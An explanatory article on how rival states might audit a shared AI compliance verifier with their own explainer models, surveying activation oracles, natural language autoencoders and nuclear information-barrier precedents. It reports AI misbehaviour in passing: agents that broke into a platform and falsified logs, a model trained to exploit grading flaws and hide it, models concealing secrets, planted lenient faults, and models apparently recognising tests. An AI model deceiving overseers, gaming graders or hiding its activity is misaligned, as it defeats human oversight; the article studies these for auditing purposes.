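# Auditing an International AI Verifier with Each Party's Own Explainer Model

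## What an AI verifier is and why AI explanations of it need checking

An AI verifier is an AI system that examines evidence and reports whether the parties to an international agreement are complying with it. A party is a state that the agreement binds, together with the developers that build AI models for that state. The agreements considered here govern which AI models a state may train, which it may use, and for what. No state is known to have deployed such a verifier. The idea belongs to a young field called AI verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes this as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. The field starts from an old arms control problem. A state that restrains its own programme while a rival secretly continues ends up at a disadvantage, so each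 may refuse to restrain itself unless it can find out what the other is doing.

### Reading records from a data centre

One task for an AI verifier would be to read records sampled from a data centre and report whether a workload, meaning one job run on the centre's chips, broke the rules. Cankaya describes how such records could be created between states that do not trust each other in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and invites experts to find mistakes in it.

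Network taps, small devices on the cables between machines, capture evidence of each workload. From each record the system computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the record. The state that owns the data centre keeps the records and hands over only the hashes, which commits it to one version of events without revealing it. Later the inspecting state picks some hashes at random and demands the records behind them. The owner feeds those records into a sealed evaluation environment inside the facility, where software tests them against the rules and releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

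An AI verifier would do the testing. An ordinary program would be enough for some rules. For example, Cankaya's illustrative list includes a requirement that states run only approved models, which a program can check by comparing fingerprints of the model files. The list also bans certain uses, including covert influence campaigns and fraud, and Cankaya regards an approved model doing forbidden work as the hardest violation to detect. Ten thousand short messages about a water shortage might be a public information drive or a foreign propaganda operation, and a person or an AI has to read them to judge which.

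In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list a related option, a "mutually trusted AI system" that evaluates a state's models and lets the other side learn the result without revealing the secrets behind it. They thought such a system would be very useful but would depend on favourable developments in AI technology. Most of the difficulty is in getting both sides to trust the system.

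### What states would gain and what they would fear

Two reasons to use an AI are the volume of records and their confidentiality. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day even when it samples sparsely. If a human inspector needed five minutes for each record, checking one million records a day would take more than 10,000 inspectors. The records also contain trade secrets and customers' data, which an inspector from a rival state would remember. An AI can read them on a machine that never leaves the building, and the state being inspected can then wipe the machine's memory.

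However, the whole system now depends on the verifier's judgment. Cankaya's plan borrows the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography. This is a cheat who wants above all to stay hidden, and who holds back when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Random sampling can make that chance high with little effort. If a state hides 3,000 forbidden workloads and the inspecting side samples one record in a thousand, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

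That figure, however, is only the chance that a forbidden record reaches the verifier. If the verifier recognises nine out of ten of the violations it reads, independently of one another, the chance of detection falls only slightly, to 93%. If it recognises one in fifty, the chance falls to about 6%, even though every tap, hash and guard has worked as designed. When the verifier misses the violations, the inspecting state gets the same clean report it would get if its rival were honest.

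The developer that supplied the underlying model might have deliberately trained it to be that lenient toward one side. The leniency could also be accidental, if most violations in the training examples happened to come from the other side's data centres. Ordinary mistakes are a danger too, whether the verifier misses violations or flags innocent records. At two million records a day, wrongly flagging one innocent record in 100,000 produces twenty false accusations daily. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the inspecting side treats every technical fault as a deliberate breach.

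The verifier might also pursue aims that nobody gave it. There is a precedent for this from 2026, though the worry sounds more speculative than the others. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Similar behavior by a verifier would defeat its purpose, which is to give a true account of logs.

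The parties would first test the verifier on records whose correct verdicts they already know. These tests catch crude faults but are weaker against a fault that appears only under particular conditions, such as when a record has the formatting of one state's data centres and concerns one kind of use. Testers cannot try every combination, and whoever planted the fault knows which combination to keep out of the tests. This is why the parties would also look inside the verifier.

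### Why people need a second AI to read the first

With present technology, a verifier that can judge the meaning of text would be a neural network, like the language models behind chatbots. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable constants. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these constants by adjusting them little by little to improve the network's answers. The arithmetic runs in layers. As the network processes a record, each layer takes in lists of numbers, computes new ones and passes them on. The last layer's numbers determine the verdict. The lists produced along the way are called the network's activations.

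Anyone with access to the verifier can save its activations to a file, but interpreting them is hard. A single word of a record may produce thousands of numbers at each of dozens of layers, and one number seldom corresponds to one idea. Asking the verifier for its reasons is not a reliable alternative, because a network can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its verdict.

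Researchers have therefore begun to use AI to do the reading. An explainer model, or explainer, is a language model that describes in words what another model represents or computes internally. Two kinds are activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back. An auditor with a working explainer could ask whether the verifier took into account whose data centre the record came from when it reached a particular verdict.

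People ask an explainer about the verifier because they cannot inspect the verifier themselves. The explainer answers in fluent prose, but it is also a neural network that people cannot read unaided. It may have misread the verifier's activations, or its developer may have trained it to leave certain things out. An auditor who doubts it could use a second explainer to check the first, but the second would need checking too.

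Between rival states, trust also depends on who built the verifier. Cankaya proposes that a state should never trust software in a verification system unless it is formally verifiable (open to mathematical proof that it does what it should) or the state built it itself. A large neural network fails the first condition because no known method can prove that it judges evidence fairly. Two rivals also cannot each have built the same verifier themselves, so under this rule at least one of them must always distrust it. The same problem would apply to a single explainer that both had to rely on.

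### The proposed cross-check

The proposal under study tries to work with this distrust by having each party bring an explainer that it built or chose itself. All the explainers examine the same verifier on the same inputs. Each party produces its report without seeing the others, and the parties then compare the reports in a step called the cross-check.

Cankaya's hardware design uses a similar principle. Several processors from different supply chains compute the same hash, and a mismatch exposes a fault or fraud without anyone having to trust a rival's chip. Explainers are harder to compare because a hash has one correct value, while two honest explainers may describe the same activations in different words or notice different things in them. Agreement between explainers is also harder to interpret. Developers in different countries train their models on much the same text by much the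 same methods, so their models may miss the same fault. Correlated errors, which two models make on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict, set the technical limit on what a cross-check can achieve. The political appeal of a cross-check does not depend on them in the same way, because a government may accept a finding from its own explainer that it would dismiss from a rival's.

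So the circularity remains, but the cross-check changes the question from whether one explainer is reliable to whether all the explainers, built by different and partly hostile people, could be wrong in the same way. There is at least some hope of answering the second question by experiment.

In an imaginary example, states A and B are rivals with large AI industries, and C is a neutral state with a smaller one. A and B have agreed to run only approved models and to keep them out of covert influence campaigns, and one AI verifier reads sampled records from both countries. Officials in B come to suspect that the verifier treats the same incriminating material as less serious when the record comes from one of A's data centres. They point to a record that the verifier passed as advertising, in which a model in A wrote thousands of posts in the voices of invented citizens of B.

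All three states audit the verifier, each with its own explainer, in an environment that all three help to guard. If the verifier is biased, A gains from a report that finds no bias. B gains from a report of bias whether or not there is any. C has less at stake, though its developers may have got their methods or models from A or B. Suppose all three explainers report that the verifier classed the posts as advertising because of their wording, and that their origin played no part. B's officials must then decide how much to believe this. They would face a different decision if only B's explainer reported that the origin had mattered.

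### The position in December 2026

The use of explainers by rival states to audit a shared AI verifier is still only a proposal, though explainers do exist as research tools. As of early December 2026, no publicly known international agreement gives an AI system the job of checking compliance, and much of the equipment that would supply a verifier with records does not exist. Baker and colleagues found that some security features built into AI chips are already common, and that states could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with relatively little preparation. But they judged that determined states could probably get around the technical layers of verification, such as network taps, until research has advanced substantially.

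Diplomacy between the United States and China has moved faster than many observers expected a year earlier, but it has not reached verification. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), match closely, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) pointed out that the White House did not say when the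 channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing methods would not require either country to let the other examine its models.

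Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A verifier, human or artificial, would also have no rule to apply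 until the two governments decided which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Experts who spoke to VOA about the September dialogue expected it to lead to incident notification at most, not comprehensive governance. One of them, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents.

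CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes an accord between the Trump administration and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. This is the only commitment to outside auditing in these reports that has a date, and it is a domestic US accord that does not include China. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

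## How explainer models work and where one alone goes wrong

A, B and C would each have to choose a kind of explainer before they could audit the verifier. They could use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an older method, feature labelling, which names the recurring patterns inside a network. Developers judge each kind by a different score. If C's officials report that a record's origin played no part in a verdict, their explainer's score is much of the evidence they can offer for trusting it, so it matters what the score measures.

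### Labelling features

The single numbers in an activation reveal little, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many of the numbers that appear when the network processes a certain kind of text. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training rewards accurate rebuilding whether or not people can understand the patterns. Someone then has to work out what each pattern stands for.

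To label a feature, researchers run the target network over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. If one feature in the verifier is strongest on slogans, product names and discount codes, the model might label it "advertising copy". To score the label, a second model receives the label and some new text, but not the activations, and predicts how strong the feature will be at each word. The score is high when the predictions match the real values. Šekrst and Geld trace the method to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who automated it in 2023 for single neurons of the language model GPT-2.

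A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature appears. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers warned that the score cannot show whether the label captures what the feature does or only something correlated with it. Suppose most of the advertising in the test texts came from A's data centres. A feature that responds to the formatting of A's records would then be strongest on advertisements, and the label "advertising copy" would score well until someone tested it on advertisements from B.

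A feature with an accurate label may also have little effect on the network's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examined this in GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters. The model had to finish sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, so the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Some features responded strongly to particular names. Removing one weakened the model's preference for that name, but with fifteen removed at once the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. Those fifteen accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary. More selective features tended to affect the output less (a correlation of −0.56). These figures come from one researcher, one small model and one task, so they may not carry over to a verifier. They do show that finding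 a feature labelled "record from A" is not enough to establish bias.

### Asking an activation oracle

With an activation oracle, the auditor chooses the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by giving a copy of the target model some extra training, so that it accepts activations as part of its input. They first run the target model on a text and save the activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question in ordinary words, such as whether the text is positive. As the oracle processes the prompt, they add each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching placeholder, just after its second layer:

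h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by ‖v‖ scales the saved activation to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ then gives it the length of the activation already there. This keeps an unusually large activation from overwhelming the prompt and an unusually small one from having little effect.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the target model is following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to answer questions about the instruction. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement in it is true. In the rest, the oracle has to reproduce up to twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before or after the saved activations. For a model with eight billion parameters, the training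 took the equivalent of ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which even a state with C's smaller industry could afford.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that had learned to conceal information. One group of twenty models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers saved activations from conversations in which the word did not appear, then asked the oracle about it directly. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals. Another model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and on that test the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. The oracles had never trained on activations from these altered models, so the results are evidence that they can find information that is absent from the text. For an auditor, however, the 21% result means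 that direct questions about a real secret failed about four times in five.

### Answers that may not come from the activations

An oracle's score is its share of correct answers on questions with known answers, but a correct answer may not come from the target model's reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, count about 600,000 training examples in which the oracle must produce neighbouring words. This training makes the oracle good at recovering the text around an activation, and it can answer many questions from that text alone. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, calls this text inversion. If the disputed record names a ministry in A as the customer, an oracle could recover the name and answer that the verifier was considering the record's origin, even though the name would be in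 the activations whether or not it influenced the verdict.

Jakkli and colleagues tried to rule this out in tests published in March 2026. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They took 54 neutral passages from the model's workings, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions. Because the words were the same but only one problem lacked a fact, an oracle that read the activations should often have answered differently for the two versions. The oracle they tested gave the same answer for 53 of the 54 passages. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

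Another of their tests resembles what B's officials suspect of the verifier. The researchers chose questions on which the model changed its answer after the user hinted at a preference, while its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The oracle had to tell answers given with a hint from those given without one. It scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but this figure is rough because the test used only ten prompts with a hint and ten without. A simple classifier fitted to the same activations scored 0.77, although the researchers tested it on its training examples, which inflates its score.

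The oracles' answers were also hard to use. A language model acting as judge rated 49.4% of 77 answers vague or generic. Answers that were more specific were often made up. When asked to predict the result of a sum before the model wrote it, the oracle kept giving 10 and 12, whether the true result was 138 or −8,369. In about 2,300 places where the model switched from one line of reasoning to another, about 10% of the oracle's explanations were both correct and specific. That share fell to about 5% once the researchers excluded cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

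An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it can also answer from its own general knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues saw this when they asked an oracle built from Qwen, a Chinese model, what Qwen was withholding about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well on most prompts. The oracle sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations, apparently because the extra training had weakened its own censorship. In an audit between rivals, if B's explainer had absorbed the claim that A runs influence campaigns, it might report that the verifier had recognised one, whatever the activations contained.

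The oracle did better when the researchers nudged the model slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the change while the text still looked almost normal, and a language model that read only the text did not. These oracles were the first to be publicly released. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data that makes it harder for an oracle to answer from nearby text, which reduced invention and vagueness modestly but significantly.

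Oracles are also sensitive to how a question is worded. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained some oracles of their own at the AI developer Anthropic and found that rephrasing a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They suspect that oracles build false answers around what the question contains. If an auditor from B asks whether the record's origin affected the verdict, the question itself introduces an idea that the oracle could build a false answer around.

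Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, doubt that trained explainers add much. They stored 26 million activations with the text around each one. An ordinary language model then looked up the stored activations most similar to a new one and worked out what their texts had in common. This method did better than a released oracle and a sparse autoencoder at finding the main subjects of a passage and at recovering secrets. The researchers conclude that explainers do not yet extract insights beyond their training data. If they are right, an explainer is least useful for faults that nobody has seen before.

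### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder needs no question and no examples with known answers. The version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built consists of two modified copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer from which the activation came. It reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. With *h* for the original and *ĥ* for the rebuilt version, training tries to reduce the average squared distance between them:

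loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by direct correction towards the right numbers. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the openly released versions, it writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that gave the best reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. It compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

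FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of about 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula does not require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, before the main training the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages while imagining what a language model reading each one would be attending to. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This alone brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting far from the style it had learned. The explanations are therefore readable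 because the verbalizer first learned to imitate Claude's guesses about another model, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully.

They also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. Rewording the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer would provide a stricter test, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between the usual score and the score from such an independent reconstructor.

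A high FVE therefore proves that a text contains enough information to rebuild most of an activation. At 0.7, however, 30% of the variation is still missing, and whatever tells the verifier that a record came from A could be in that part. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove that training can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. If activations all have length 1, the lowest error that any reconstructor can expect after reading a given text is

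2 − 2‖μ‖

where *μ* is the average of all the activations that the text might describe. Imagine four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the lowest error is 2. A text that rules out up and down has halved the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, and the lowest error is still 2. The verbalizer gains nothing from including the information.

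There is also good evidence that autoencoders do read activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic on activations, for example subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman". Where they used the activations of the words themselves, the verbalizer's text contained the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example) in 80% to 87% of cases, and almost never contained the subtracted word. The verbalizer cannot have just recovered a nearby passage, because the combined activation did not come from any passage.

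Autoencoders have helped in audits too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian well before the model began its answer, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another exercise, AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading system and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing the model's training data. Their success depended on the layer the autoencoder read, which was just before the middle of the network. Explanations from autoencoders that read activations two-thirds of the way through did not mention the grading system's flaws.

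### Invented details

All the autoencoders studied so far make fluent but false statements, a fault researchers call confabulation. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained referred to a chronicle the passage did not mention. They found that general themes were right more often than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

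Lek and colleagues measured how common the fault is in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for other developers' models. They used a language model to split each explanation into claims and compare these with the text the target model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in that text or contradicted it. For example, one source sentence gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three different real names, all wrong.

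The same explanations were still informative. A language model that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the source text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time, and it correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about features such as topic and tense. In the singer example, the names are wrong, but each is still a person's name in a sentence about what he is really called, and that is enough to choose the right continuation. A claim that the text doesn't support may also be true of the activation, which may contain a guess about what comes next. But an auditor who needs to know which state's ministry ordered a workload cannot use an explanation that is right only about a ministry being involved.

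More training may not fix this fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with the FVE. The studies used different models and measures, so the trend is unsettled, but neither found the drop in false or unsupported claims that one would expect if better reconstruction made explanations more truthful. Lek and colleagues also propose a different training signal, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims in their tests.

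### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld argued that the difficulty goes deeper than a high error rate, because a text can identify an activation without truly describing what it does. In their example, the first part of an explanation is that an activation appears on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the claim was true.

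An earlier result from Chalnev, who independently arrived at much the same design, fits this argument. An explanation was enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers applied to the same activations were better at sorting them into categories.

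The best reply comes from experiments in which researchers edit an explanation and watch what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation at the line break suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. They took the difference between the two results, Δ, and added it to the model's own activation:

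h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

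Another experiment answers the objection that a text full of mice simply made the word "mouse" more likely. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the difference between the original and edited versions as before. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit had only replaced "reward" with "penalty". The setting was fragile, and the researchers note that the original behaviour does not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

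Šekrst and Geld accept these results but don't think they give any reason to trust the reconstruction score. In their view, the edited word leads the reconstructor to a different region of possible activations, and a false description that led to the same region would have scored just as well. The researchers learned something about the state's role by changing it and watching the output. The state might still be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, since all of these would respond to the same change. This seems right, and the experiments are still valuable because they support the claims tested in this way, though not the other claims in the same explanation.

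An explainer's claims are hardest to test where auditors most want its help, such as in finding out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those the model had never voiced a suspicion. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and the rate on evaluations fell when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that merely responds to artificial-looking text would produce the same pattern. The parties would meet this problem when they tried the verifier on records whose correct verdicts they already knew. An explanation suggesting that the verifier had recognised a test record would be worth pursuing, but the parties would have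 no known answer to check it against.

### What an auditor could conclude about the verifier

Suppose C's explainer is a natural language autoencoder. At many points in the disputed record, the explainer's text describes promotional writing in the voices of satisfied customers. In two places it adds that the verifier is ignoring the customer's identity. C's officials conclude that the record's wording decided the verdict and that its origin had no effect.

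An auditor could give some weight to the recurring promotional theme and could check any names and quotations against the record. The remark about disregarding the customer's identity is a claim about the verifier's reasoning, which neither the record nor the FVE can confirm. Šekrst and Geld recommend that auditors keep such claims in a separate field, mark them as hypotheses until tested, and assume they are wrong at least as often as the claims that can be checked. For the four released autoencoders, auditors would therefore presume that most individual claims are unreliable. This rule is a precaution, since nobody has measured how often claims about reasoning are wrong.

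The conclusion that origin played no part is even weaker, because it rests on what the explainer left out. The relevant information could be at another layer, or in a part of the activation that the explanation does not capture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a fault that someone planted in it. An explainer's own training can also make it lose the ability to report a particular concept. Each token of the record takes about 500 tokens to explain, and explaining every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand, so the auditors would read explanations for only a sample of a long record. C could ask an activation oracle directly whether the origin mattered, but a "no" would be weak evidence because the tool missed most of the secret words it was asked about.

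A report that the origin did matter would be no more reliable, but the auditors could test it. They could copy the record, replace the details that point to A with details that point to B, and run the verifier again. If the verdict changed from advertising to influence campaign, all three states could repeat the test, and A could not dismiss the result by attacking B's explainer. If the verdict stayed the same, the explainer might have invented the claim, or the bias might appear only under some further condition. The auditors could then edit the explanation, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether pushing the verifier's activations in the corresponding direction changed its verdict. A single explainer is most useful for suggesting which of the many possible variations of a record to test. If it reports no bias, the auditors have no such test to run, and the report should do little to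 reassure B's officials.

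## Choosing between one shared explainer and one for each party

B's officials will want to know who built an explainer before they give its report any weight. The three states could certify one explainer together, have an international body build one, or each bring their own. The choice affects who has to trust whom, how far a hidden defect spreads, and how much the audit costs a state like C, which has no frontier models. None of the options prevents an explainer's ordinary mistakes, since an autoencoder that makes up names will do so whoever owns it.

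### Three arrangements

Suppose a developer in A trains an explainer, and all three states examine its code, training data and weights (the adjustable constants) before certifying it. Instead of trusting the developer, B then has to trust its own inspectors to have found anything the developer hid. The inspectors would mostly run test cases, and they might never try the one combination, such as advertising records from A, for which the developer had trained the explainer to leave out the origin. All three states would then receive the same clean report, which would look more reliable than it was because all three had certified the explainer. This arrangement saves C the expense of developing its own model, though C still needs capable testers.

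States that rely on an international body have to trust both its staff and the supplier of its underlying model. The body probably could not afford to train a frontier model from scratch, so it would start from one made in A or B. It would also struggle to hire. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hidden defect would again affect every state. However, the body has no stake in the verdict, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

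The body could also compare the explainer's reports with other evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear programmes, comparing a state's declarations with the findings of IAEA inspectors and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. C would pay a share of the budget and get analysis that it could not produce alone.

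If each state brings its own explainer, each has to trust only its own developers, provided that all the explainers receive the same activations from the same verifier. A defect planted in A's explainer affects only A's report. This arrangement is hardest for C. It could cheaply make an explainer from a copy of the verifier, but that explainer would be derived from the model under suspicion. To get one with a different origin, C would have to buy, borrow or download another developer's model.

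### Why warhead inspectors could not share a device

Nuclear arms control has long involved devices that two rivals must both trust. For example, an inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. Measuring the radiation from the container could confirm this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, which *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines as technology and procedures that keep the host's secrets from the inspector while supporting an accurate check of the host's declaration. In the simplest case, a detector and a small computer sit in a closed box that shows only "pass" or "fail".

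*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, distinguishes two kinds of assurance that such a box needs. Certification assures the host that the box leaks nothing, and authentication assures the inspector that its reports are true. Each is fairly straightforward alone, but they conflict because the last side to handle the box in private could alter it. The inspector could add a hidden transmitter, or the host could add a switch that always produces a "pass". Each side therefore insists on being the last to examine the box in private.

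The Los Alamos researchers propose that the two sides design the box together and that the host then certifies several copies. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and takes one or more others home to dismantle. Suppose that the host has secretly altered *k* of ten copies, and that the inspector's laboratory always recognises an altered one. If the inspector takes one copy home, the chance that an altered copy does the measurement while the laboratory gets a clean one is

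(*k* / 10) × ((10 − *k*) / 9)

The host's chance of cheating successfully is highest, at about 28%, when it alters five copies. If the inspector takes four copies home, the host's best chance falls to about 11%. But random selection gives no protection against a flaw in the design both sides approved, because every copy would contain it.

Developers can copy software exactly, and the parties can compare hashes to confirm that every copy is the same. This gives an explainer, with little effort, the assurance that random selection gives hardware, but any flaw in the approved design would still be in every copy. MacArthur and colleagues try to prevent such flaws by barring either side from adding a "black box" to the design, meaning any part that the other side does not fully understand. A modern processor can hardly meet that rule, though a simple circuit can. According to *Development of a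 General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, all but the simplest measurements need a complex processing device, which makes both kinds of assurance difficult and slow to obtain. Cankaya cites an attack that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, because it changes only the impurities in a chip's silicon and not its layout.

Testing the finished box is hard too. The natural test objects contain kilograms of the host's weapons material, and the test takes place in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an inspector could put a reference object in the box without the host knowing which one it was. A joint project between the United Kingdom and Norway avoided part of this problem. Hoibraten (2011) reports that they built two prototypes, one in each country, from an agreed design. They used radioactive cobalt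 in place of weapons material, which, as the UK Government explains, let the participants discuss every technical problem freely. The project shows that two friendly countries can design a box together when it measures a substance neither needs to hide.

*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) traces research on these two kinds of assurance back thirty years. Cankaya judges that this research has failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. Some researchers have since looked for ways to avoid electronics. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues that protects the warhead's secrets without relying on electronics or software.

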